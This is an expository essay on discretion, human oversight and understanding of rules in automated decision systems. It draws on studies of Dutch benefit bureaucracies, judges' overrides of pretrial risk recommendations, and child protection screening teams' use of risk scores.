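# Human discretion, oversight and understanding of rules in automated decision systems

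## Discretion, oversight and understanding: the terms and the theory

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about people. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as an income limit for a benefit. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from past cases. A person usually remains somewhere in the process. In the Netherlands in the early 1980s, for example, officers who handled student grant applications could accept or reject a result that the computer had already worked out. Formally they still assessed each application, but in practice, according to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), they merely pressed a button to accept.

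Before the first computers arrived in the mid-1960s, officers in the same office knew most of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They also gave women smaller grants than men because they reasoned that women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for university too. Discretion is the room a person has to choose between permitted outcomes in a particular case, and these officers had a great deal of it, with both good and bad results. By the 1980s, the only discretion officers had left was the override, which is a decision by a person that departs from what the system recommended or produced.

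### Why front-line staff have discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of officials like these in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges decide individual cases all day. Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that they make policy as well as carry it out, because their decisions add up to the policy that citizens experience.

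More rules do not necessarily reduce workers' discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce them only selectively. Many situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance, as when a police officer walks into a fight. The public also wants some decisions to take account of the individual, and expects a judge, for example, to weigh the circumstances of an offence as well as its category. Lipsky added that discretion persists partly because it supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

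How staff use this discretion depends heavily on time. Lipsky cites an observer of one court who found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. A legal services lawyer might represent 80 to 100 clients but work actively for about a dozen. Hiring more people gives only brief relief, because better service attracts more demand. So workers develop shortcuts, such as sorting people into types, rationing their attention and processing cases by category. A worker with one minute per case also has an obvious reason to accept an answer supplied by software, though Lipsky was not writing about software.

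Staff can also use their discretion against the rules. Hospitals for American veterans could not treat outpatients, except for tests before an expected admission, and doctors stretched the exception to cover people they had little intention of admitting. When the hospitals allowed outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months. In 1968, the Boston housing authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects by race, under which applicants would receive offers only from the three projects with the most vacancies. Employees who wanted to go on favouring elderly white tenants coached them on how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing. Any defence of front-line discretion has to account for cases like Boston's, which give automation much of its appeal.

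### From the desk to the code

Bovens and Zouridis describe the Dutch grants office as passing through three kinds of organisation. It began as a street-level bureaucracy, in which officers decide and computers at most store the records. This started to change with small conveniences, such as printing decisions from a template. Each automated step forced the office to formalise the step before it. The template required fixed categories of decision, and these required a standard method of assessment, which determined in advance which facts an officer should collect.

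The result was a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff deal with cases through fixed forms on a computer. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the grants officers. They typed in what students had written, and the computer produced and printed the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 the form processors began to disappear, because students entered their own data and other agencies supplied the rest. Bovens and Zouridis call the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which software designers have taken over from front-line staff in making the choices that determine outcomes.

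The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. A Dutch police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central collection agency around a computer system. A camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data and the system sends out a fixed fine. A driver can appeal to the prosecutor, though few do, and a missing sign no longer lowers the amount.

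An invented rule shows what happens to a choice on the way from the desk to the software. Suppose the law reads: "A student whose parents refuse to contribute receives the full grant." At the desk, an officer reads the letters, perhaps telephones the father, and decides whether this is a refusal or a quarrel that will be over by Christmas. A programmer cannot leave the word "refuse" open, and writes something like:

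`if months_without_parental_payment >= 12 then grant = full`

Someone chose the twelve-month threshold, and it now applies to every student in the country. A student whose father stopped paying eleven months ago gets the smaller grant, and a clerk who finds this absurd has no field in which to record an objection. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) points out that an official could soften a rule for one person, but softening a coded rule requires someone to redesign the system. Designers can also get the law wrong. The administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the Dutch grants software.

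Bovens and Zouridis do not regret that software has replaced officials who could look out of the window to see who came by car. But they worry that rigid treatment becomes arbitrary in its own way when it ignores relevant facts, and that nobody holds the designers to account. They propose publishing the decision trees and adding hardship clauses, which let citizens bring up circumstances that the program leaves out. They limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if-then structure, which excludes teaching, nursing and most police work.

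Within those limits, the prediction has held up well. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. Officials handle the rest, mostly cases that a fraud rule has flagged or that involve another country. The software therefore also determines which cases an official sees. Little has changed in law, since ministers and senior managers must still approve what the engineers propose.

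### Whether automation removes discretion or moves it

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, named the two main positions in the research. The curtailment thesis is that technology reduces or abolishes the discretion of front-line staff. The enablement thesis is that it gives staff and citizens more resources to act with, especially information. Bovens and Zouridis mostly take the curtailment view, but add that the discretion front-line staff lose passes to the system's designers.

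Other work finds that front-line officials still have discretion, though it is harder to see. Even Zouridis and colleagues concede that in complicated areas of law, officials can still steer the result through what they enter into the system. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that digital tools gave front-line workers more information about their clients, but that the workers used the tools only in part and kept to their traditional way of dealing with clients.

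Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, distinguish the discretion an organisation grants, the discretion staff use and the discretion staff feel they have. They tested the curtailment thesis on 549 inspectors of the Dutch food and product safety authority. They expected automation to make inspectors feel less free, and therefore to become stricter and less accommodating. Automation was associated with less felt freedom and stricter application of the rules. Contrary to the prediction, it was also associated with taking more account of the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors. The felt loss of freedom explained neither shift. De Boer and Raaphorst conclude that they found no evidence for curtailment. It seems safer to conclude only that the inspectors felt curtailed, but that this feeling did not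 explain the changes in their behaviour.

Reviews of the literature lean towards a mixed answer. Busch and Henriksen, who covered 44 articles published up to January 2017, concluded that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. Northcott (2025), in *Automating street-level discretion*, lists several mechanisms that may have opposing effects. Standard procedures, closer monitoring by superiors and the loss of face-to-face meetings would seem to narrow a worker's choices, while better exchange of information could widen them. Northcott also finds that staff use various strategies to resist standardisation. Johansson (2025), in *Research on digital discretion*, reviewed 168 articles, most of which describe workers whose role and sense of their job change with the technology. Johansson criticises this research for focusing on how individual workers cope with new tools and ignoring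 the politics that produced the policy.

How much discretion automation removes may well depend on the kind of work. Putri and Syahrina's *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* compared 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and found the greatest loss of discretion in employment services and the least in policing. This ranking is better treated as a hypothesis because the evidence is thin. Thirteen of the studies concern welfare and public health, while only one concerns policing and one the courts.

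### Where the person stands

"A human is involved" can describe very different jobs.

| Position | What the person does | How the person can change the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entering data | Records or classifies the facts of the case | By describing the case differently |
| Taking advice | Decides after seeing a recommendation or score | By giving the output little weight |
| Approving | Confirms or rejects a decision that the software has prepared | By refusing to confirm it |
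| Reviewing afterwards | Examines a decision already in effect, often after a complaint | By reversing it, perhaps after the harm is done |
| Designing | Writes the rule and chooses its inputs and thresholds | By changing it for everybody at once |

One employee may hold several of these positions, as when a caseworker fills in a form and then signs the resulting decision. The advice is often a risk score, a number used to rank people by their predicted chance of a later event, such as a new arrest. The same positions exist in companies that use software to assign, schedule, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers, a practice researchers call algorithmic management.

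A human in the loop is a person who must act before the system's output takes effect. Putri and Syahrina, following a typology by Boos, distinguish this from a human on the loop, where the output takes effect unless the person steps in. The difference matters most when the person is busy, because an output they don't get to takes effect only if they are on the loop. Lawyers also use the term "meaningful human involvement" for the requirement that the person's part be more than a formality and be able to change the outcome.

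### What it means to understand the rule

A person can have either discretion or understanding without the other. For example, a clerk at the Dutch fines agency could know the tariff by heart but be unable to change any fine.

Understanding a rule has three parts: knowing what an output means, knowing which inputs produce it and how, and knowing why a particular case came out as it did. For example, a tax official who receives a return flagged by the fraud rules knows the flag means that someone should check the return by hand, but may not know which features of a return raise a flag. Even with the full list of features, the official may be unable to explain this particular flag, because the income figure behind it came from an employer's payroll software and nobody in the tax office has checked it.

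Designers may not understand the rules any better than the clerks do. In the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems, Zouridis and colleagues found that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process, because the programs were old and years of additions had obscured the rules.

### The trouble with supervising a machine

Agencies and companies often respond to worries about automation by keeping a person in charge of the exceptions. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is harder than it sounds, drawing mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

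Manual skill and knowledge of the process both fade without practice, and automation takes that practice away. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner, and people readily recall only the knowledge they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who must step in suddenly has no time for this. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

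People also struggle to monitor automated systems. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" for a more basic reason. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if the organisation bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail.

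A caseworker usually has more time to act than a plant operator, because a benefit file can wait a day. But when software handles all the easy files, the caseworker gets only the hard ones and loses the routine cases on which people learn the job. Partial automation may also lead to errors. Bovens and Zouridis cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, in which expert systems (programs that apply legal rules to a case) improved the legal quality of decisions when they covered the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis remark that the screen-level office may therefore be the worst of their three types.

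Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. In a related pattern, selective adherence, people follow the advice mainly when it agrees with a stereotype or with what they already believed.

### Four questions

We therefore learn little from knowing only that a person is involved in a process. We first need to know what the person may decide, which depends on their position and on what the law and the software allow. We then need to know what they know of the rule, in each of the three senses above.

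Whether officials override a system also depends on how difficult it is for them to disagree with it. An official with full authority to override may still have to justify every departure in writing, work under a supervisor who counts departures, or fall behind on other cases while deciding. Lipsky's account of caseloads suggests that small burdens like these can matter more than the formal power to override. Temperament and training also matter. *Digital Discretion Acceptance and Impact in Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Busch, 2019) surveyed 125 Norwegian front-line officials and found that professional identity explained how much they valued their discretion better than the complexity of decisions did.

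The last question is what the record shows officials did. The rate at which they accept the software's recommendations can be misleading. If an official accepts 97 of 100, the recommendations may be good and the official attentive, or the official may have stopped reading them. To tell which, someone has to find the cases in which the software was wrong and check what the official did with them.

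## Bail judges and a recommendation they may overrule

American judges who decide what happens to people between arrest and trial are freer than most officials to disagree with software. A judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money (bail), or keep the defendant in jail. In many courts the judge first sees a risk score and a recommendation, and may ignore both. Courts record whether released defendants miss a court date or commit a new offence, so researchers can compare judges' overrides with what happened afterwards, at least for those released.

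### From a few facts to a recommendation

Most of these tools are simple. The one Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 was a checklist. A pretrial officer, who is a court employee, interviewed the defendant and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had missed court before, had another case pending or had a verified local address. The answers added points, and a total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge and could share the level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes. Albright (2025) notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that these levels only rank defendants. A judge who hears "moderate" knows that the defendant is riskier than a "low" one, but not whether the risk is 10 percent or 40 percent.

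Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and set a cut-off before a risk score can become a recommendation. From June 2011 a Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered 90 percent of cases, although judges had been granting such release in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature chose 14, with no change to the predictions, because it wanted more people released.

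The predictions are fairly weak. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a defendant who goes on to misbehave has a higher score than one who does not, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. There is plenty of room for a judge with information the tool lacks to improve on its predictions.

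### Sixty-two judges in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most detailed study of such overrides. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool adds up points for age, criminal record and current charges, and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16 percent of cases.

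These judges could know the rule better than judges in Kentucky, because they had training in the scoring system and a list of all the factors, from which they could work out the detailed totals. The report they received on each defendant also included facts that the tool ignores, such as a description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless and any warning from a pretrial officer. The judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

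Judges could override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18 percent of cases. Of the defendants the tool recommended detaining, 54 percent got out. Of those it recommended releasing, 12 percent stayed in jail, including people who could not pay their bail. The recommendation still had some influence. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it switched from release to detention.

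### The missing outcomes

It is hard to tell which of these overrides were mistakes. A defendant in jail can't skip court, so when a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have misbehaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent, depending on the assumption.

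Judges also differ in how many people they release. A strict judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct, even without being good at prediction. The study therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, the study compares that group with the 80 percent who have the lowest scores. A judge who is stricter than the tool's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm does as well as the algorithm.

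Take an invented example. A judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80. The algorithm would also release 80, but not quite the same ones. If all 100 went free, 15 would commit misconduct:

| Group | Defendants | Would commit misconduct if free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge and algorithm both release | 70 | 10 |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 10 | 1 |
| Both detain | 10 | 1 |

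Of the 80 defendants the judge releases, 13 (16.25 percent) commit misconduct. If the algorithm chose the 80, 11 (13.75 percent) would. Choosing 80 at random would result in 12 on average, so this judge does worse than chance.

A researcher sees outcomes only for the first two rows, because the judge jailed everyone in the other two, and can't calculate the algorithm's 11 without the third row. Angelova and colleagues use other judges' records to fill this gap. Judges in the city worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges was close to random. Suppose another judge drew a similar hundred defendants and released the 80 with the lowest scores. That judge's records would show the missing figure directly.

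Not every group has a judge that lenient, so for the defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released. They repeated this for a range of scores so they could compare every judge with an estimate.

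### Ninety percent and ten percent

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that 69 percent did worse than a random draw. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm and tended to be fairer, with smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave.

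The comparison with the algorithm is much more secure than the comparison with chance. The estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points, while the estimate that 69 percent did worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the case most favourable to the judges beyond that, at least 87 percent still did worse than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second half fairly well, so luck is not the main explanation.

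The better judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others, and at similar scores. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts the tool already uses. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. No other characteristic in the data made a detectable difference, including experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree.

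The weaker and better judges differed in how they used facts the tool leaves out. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were easier on people charged with violence against an adult and on people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, though both do predict misconduct. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money, even though the report had no information about what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.

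The two groups also reacted differently after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and money than the weaker ones did. Angelova and colleagues call all this evidence suggestive, which seems right given how few judges there were.

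### What a recommendation adds to a score

Judges usually get a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to know which one changes their decisions. In Kentucky, however, judges could already hear the risk level before a 2011 law added a recommendation for low and moderate cases, and the law did not change how risk was calculated. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

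Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off of 14 points with those just above it. Before the law took effect, those just below were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points, so the law accounts for the additional 6.2. The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already been doing in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised the chance of avoiding money bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. That is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent, since only 16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail.

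Albright explains the effect by the judges' personal liability. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Nobody observes what the jailed person would have done if released, which is also why researchers lack the data. A judge who worries about blame is therefore likely to lean towards jail. A recommendation to release weakens this incentive, because the judge can blame the legislature if the released person commits a crime.

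One group of cases supports the view that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them. Defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero were obviously low risk, so judges learned nothing new about them from the tool. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This fits the liability explanation, but the rate could also have risen because judges deferred to the legislature or wanted to avoid the effort of giving a reason. Albright has no direct measure of how much blame the judges feared.

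Defendants with the same score received the same recommendation, but its effect differed by race. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that release without money bail rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk fared about equally. Most of the new gap came from differences between judges. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and those who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the gap shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A judge could therefore have treated Black and white defendants alike and still contributed to a wider gap across the state.

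### A default that is costly to leave

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this idea into a general model. A judge chooses between a safe action (jail) and a risky one (release). Wrongly jailing someone has a cost, *a*, and a release that goes wrong has a cost, *b*. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost should release a defendant whenever the probability of misconduct is no higher than

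*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the judge releases anyone whose risk is at most 25 percent. Now suppose that a bad release costs the judge an extra amount, *d*, when the tool had recommended jail. This could be a hostile headline or an audit, or just the sharper regret of having gone against advice. The threshold falls to

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*).

If *d* is 2, the risk threshold for jail is now about 17 percent. Suppose the judge puts a defendant's risk at 20 percent after considering everything, including what the recommendation implies about that risk. Without a recommendation, the judge would release this person. If the recommendation is jail, the judge jails them, even though the estimated risk is the same. The recommendation has become a default that the judge is reluctant to depart from, so what the judge knows about the defendant does not change the decision.

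McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that a tool should give recommendations less often if people are afraid to overrule it. They suggest withholding recommendations especially in borderline cases where the tool has little to add. Judges then get less information but are free to act on what they know.

The model assumes that judges interpret their own information correctly, but most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied apparently did not. A default that discourages judges from using their private information could improve decisions when that information is mostly noise, but it would make the decisions of the best 10 percent of judges worse.

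The default also has limited influence. Kentucky's judges demanded money or detention in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Independence probably matters, since officers of the US immigration enforcement agency, who lack a judge's independence, almost never overrode their tool when it recommended detention.

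### Whether discretion should go

If most judges make things worse when they override the recommendation, removing their power to do so could reduce misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions at the judges' own release rates would prevent about 300 offences and missed court dates a year in this one city. They also estimate that releasing everybody would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, against 15.9 percent among the people the judges did release. The judges may therefore have been jailing people who were safer, on average, than those they released, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

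A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in which chance decided whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it in every case would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

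The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed and ask who ranks defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the tool's recommendations as they stand, including its harsh cut-off. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge working alone imposed it in about 25 percent. A court that abolishes discretion adopts the tool's cut-off along with its ranking, and if the cut-off is too low, the court will jail too many people even if the ranking is good. The choice of how much risk to accept passes from the judge to whoever designs the tool, much as happened in the Dutch grants office.

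Some judges outperform the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably, and their careers offer few clues. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges which facts to consider, giving them regular feedback on the people they released, and adding the useful facts to the algorithm. These proposals seem more practical than letting only the better judges override, though the study did not test them. Evidence from other fields is also mixed. Hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, while child protection workers have corrected a tool's errors.

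A more basic objection is that judges may have aims other than preventing the outcome that the tool predicts. A judge who frees a single parent despite a high score may know the risk and think it worth taking. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, however, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also checked whether the weaker judges had a slightly different aim. They counted only missed court dates, then only new crimes, then only violent ones, and then weighted each offence by its cost to society. On the last measure, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the more accurate judges were generally fairer. The objection therefore looks weak in this city, though some judges may still have had aims that the law does not allow.

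It is much stronger in sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of a new crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia, which gave its judges risk assessments to use in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response, but they overrode 57 percent of the recommendations to divert an offender from incarceration and 27 percent of the recommendations against diversion. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. They describe the pattern of departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

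Age can create such a conflict. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, so a tool that predicts reoffending will tend to score them as high risk. A judge may think that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old who did the same thing, and so pass a lighter sentence. Measured by reoffending alone, this looks like a bad override. But a critic who calls it a mistake would have to show that the judge misjudged the risk, or that the law gives youth no weight in deciding what a person deserves.

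## Child protection workers and a risk score from 1 to 20

Child protection workers in several American counties use a risk score that leaves out the report they have to decide on, whereas bail tools usually count the current charge. The workers therefore could not do their job just by following the score. In one large trial, children still seem to have come to less harm when workers could see it.

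### What the score predicts

A case begins when a teacher, doctor, relative or police officer calls a child protection hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. The agency then either screens the report in, which means sending an investigator to the family, or screens it out, often without the family hearing of it. American agencies receive about four million such calls a year and cannot visit everyone. If they wrongly screen a report out, a child may go on being hurt, or die. Wrongly screening one in puts a family through an intrusive visit for nothing and leaves the investigator less time for other children.

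In Colorado, small teams of caseworkers and supervisors usually make this choice together. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener recommends a decision and a supervisor approves it. Agencies in both states have adopted tools from Rhema Vaithianathan's research group at the Auckland University of Technology. The tools use a statistical model fitted to old cases to estimate the probability that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years of the report. The developers sort the estimates into twenty bands of equal size, and staff see the band's number, from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).

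The developers chose to predict removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious danger in an agency's own files. But officials decide whether to remove a child, so the score partly predicts what the child protection system will do. It is based on old records, mainly of the household's earlier contact with child protection.

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, describe two kinds of case in which the score and the law conflict. A child with no history may get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

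### Forty-one recorded meetings

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied what screening teams said when they saw a risk score. Douglas County, Colorado, had recently introduced its scoring tool and agreed to film screening meetings. Teams were randomly assigned to see the score or not. The 41 usable recordings, out of 52, cover 207 reports.

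The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, though some reports took one minute and others 40. They looked up the family's history, read the new report and discussed it. The teams with access to the tool opened it only after these steps. The county had told them to take the tool into account in their final decision, but they were not required to act on any score.

The staff knew little about the tool's 460 predictors. At a three-hour training session, they had heard that the score was based on past child welfare and public benefits records and not on the current report, but the session did not cover the technical details. Usually one person in the room could say what a score meant. Others admitted that they had not read the training materials, did not know which records the score was based on or did not understand it. One took a high score to mean that "there's a lot of risk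 factors". Staff also expected parents' criminal records to raise scores, although the tool did not use them. This mistake is understandable, because the teams had the same parents' court records in front of them.

Some teams made a game of guessing the score before they looked. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites research on call screeners in Allegheny County who had also learned little about how their tool worked and played a similar game to find out more. Workers can learn roughly what affects the score this way, but they can't find out that they are wrong about which inputs the tool uses.

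When the score matched a team's view, the team remarked that it made sense and went on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score it agreed with. Mid-range scores irritated people. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores "useless", since the team had to decide whether to investigate.

When a score contradicted the team's judgment, team members looked for faults in the score. They said it gave too much weight to old events or to factors such as alcohol, or that it missed the context. Some of these objections were sound. One child had been injured in a fight with their mother, and a caseworker pointed out that without the family's earlier record the score would probably have been a 1, because the tool had no information about the injury. Others were guesses about a formula that nobody in the room had seen.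 In a case of suspected neglect with a score of 19, the team screened the report out after a caseworker argued that the child had soap to wash with and "eventually made it home from school that day".

The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and both changes were towards investigation. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reconsidered some cuts that nobody could explain for certain. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because colleagues already had an open report on the child. One member was uncomfortable with the score of 20 and contacted those colleagues to propose a joint investigation.

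Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores were associated with more investigations. They found no association between the score and the log-odds of an investigation (coefficient -0.02 per point, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few reports. For a score ten points higher, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 percent lower odds of an investigation to about 80 percent higher odds.

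The test also measures influence only indirectly, because a team that never saw the score might still investigate high-scoring families more often after reading the same history. The transcripts are better evidence that the teams rarely changed their minds.

### The percentage next to the score

The screen in Douglas County also showed how likely removal was at each score. The chance was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and reached 35 percent at a score of 20. In the transcripts, the caseworkers discussed only the score.

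They could have used the percentages to set a threshold. Suppose a team decides that a visit is worthwhile if the chance of removal is at least 5 percent. Every score below 9 then counts against a visit. One undecided team saw a score of 8 and found it no help, but by this standard it was a fairly clear signal against visiting. The percentages also show that the outcome is uncertain even at the top of the scale. Of 100 children with a score of 20, the authorities would leave about 65 at home.

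In the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, risk rose much faster near the top of the scale from 1 to 20. The predicted chance of removal was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. A child with a 10 was therefore much closer in risk to a child with a 1 than to a child with a 20, though it is easy to misread a 10 as a medium risk. Workers there knew that the risk did not rise evenly, but they too seem to have talked only about the score.

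A threshold would have shown the teams whether a score of 12 counted for or against a visit, but it would not have decided any case by itself, because the legal decision depends on the new allegation. Someone would also have had to choose the threshold, as Kentucky's legislature did for bail, and the choice is hard. At a 5 percent chance of removal, the agency visits twenty children for each one it later removes, compared with about three at 35 percent.

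### A trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household was first reported, it was randomly assigned to have its children's scores either shown to teams or withheld. The household kept that assignment if someone reported it again, so teams did not see scores for the comparison group at any point in the trial. The sample has 4,681 children. Workers could ignore the tool, but their notes record a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could have looked one up.

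An agency's own records are a poor measure of whether children are safe because they depend on whom the agency chooses to visit, so the researchers used statewide hospital records. Among children whose teams could see the score, injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to about 13 per 100 children. The p-value is 0.068, so a difference at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100 if the tool had no effect.

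An index of six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergencies, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six components fell. But Grimon and Mills had registered only the components in advance, not how they would combine them, and some other ways of combining them give weaker results. They detected no change in new reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. The evidence that the tool reduced harm is promising, but a second trial could still overturn it.

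Surprisingly, the workers did not achieve this by investigating more high-scoring children. Teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the tool, and in both groups they were about as likely to investigate a high-scoring child as a low-scoring one.

Teams with the tool seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they screened out later had fewer of the worrying hospital visits, although this difference is on the edge of statistical significance. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the tool. The change was clearest among children with the top score of 20 whom teams decided not to visit. These children later suffered far more harm than average when teams worked without the tool, but only slightly more when teams had it.

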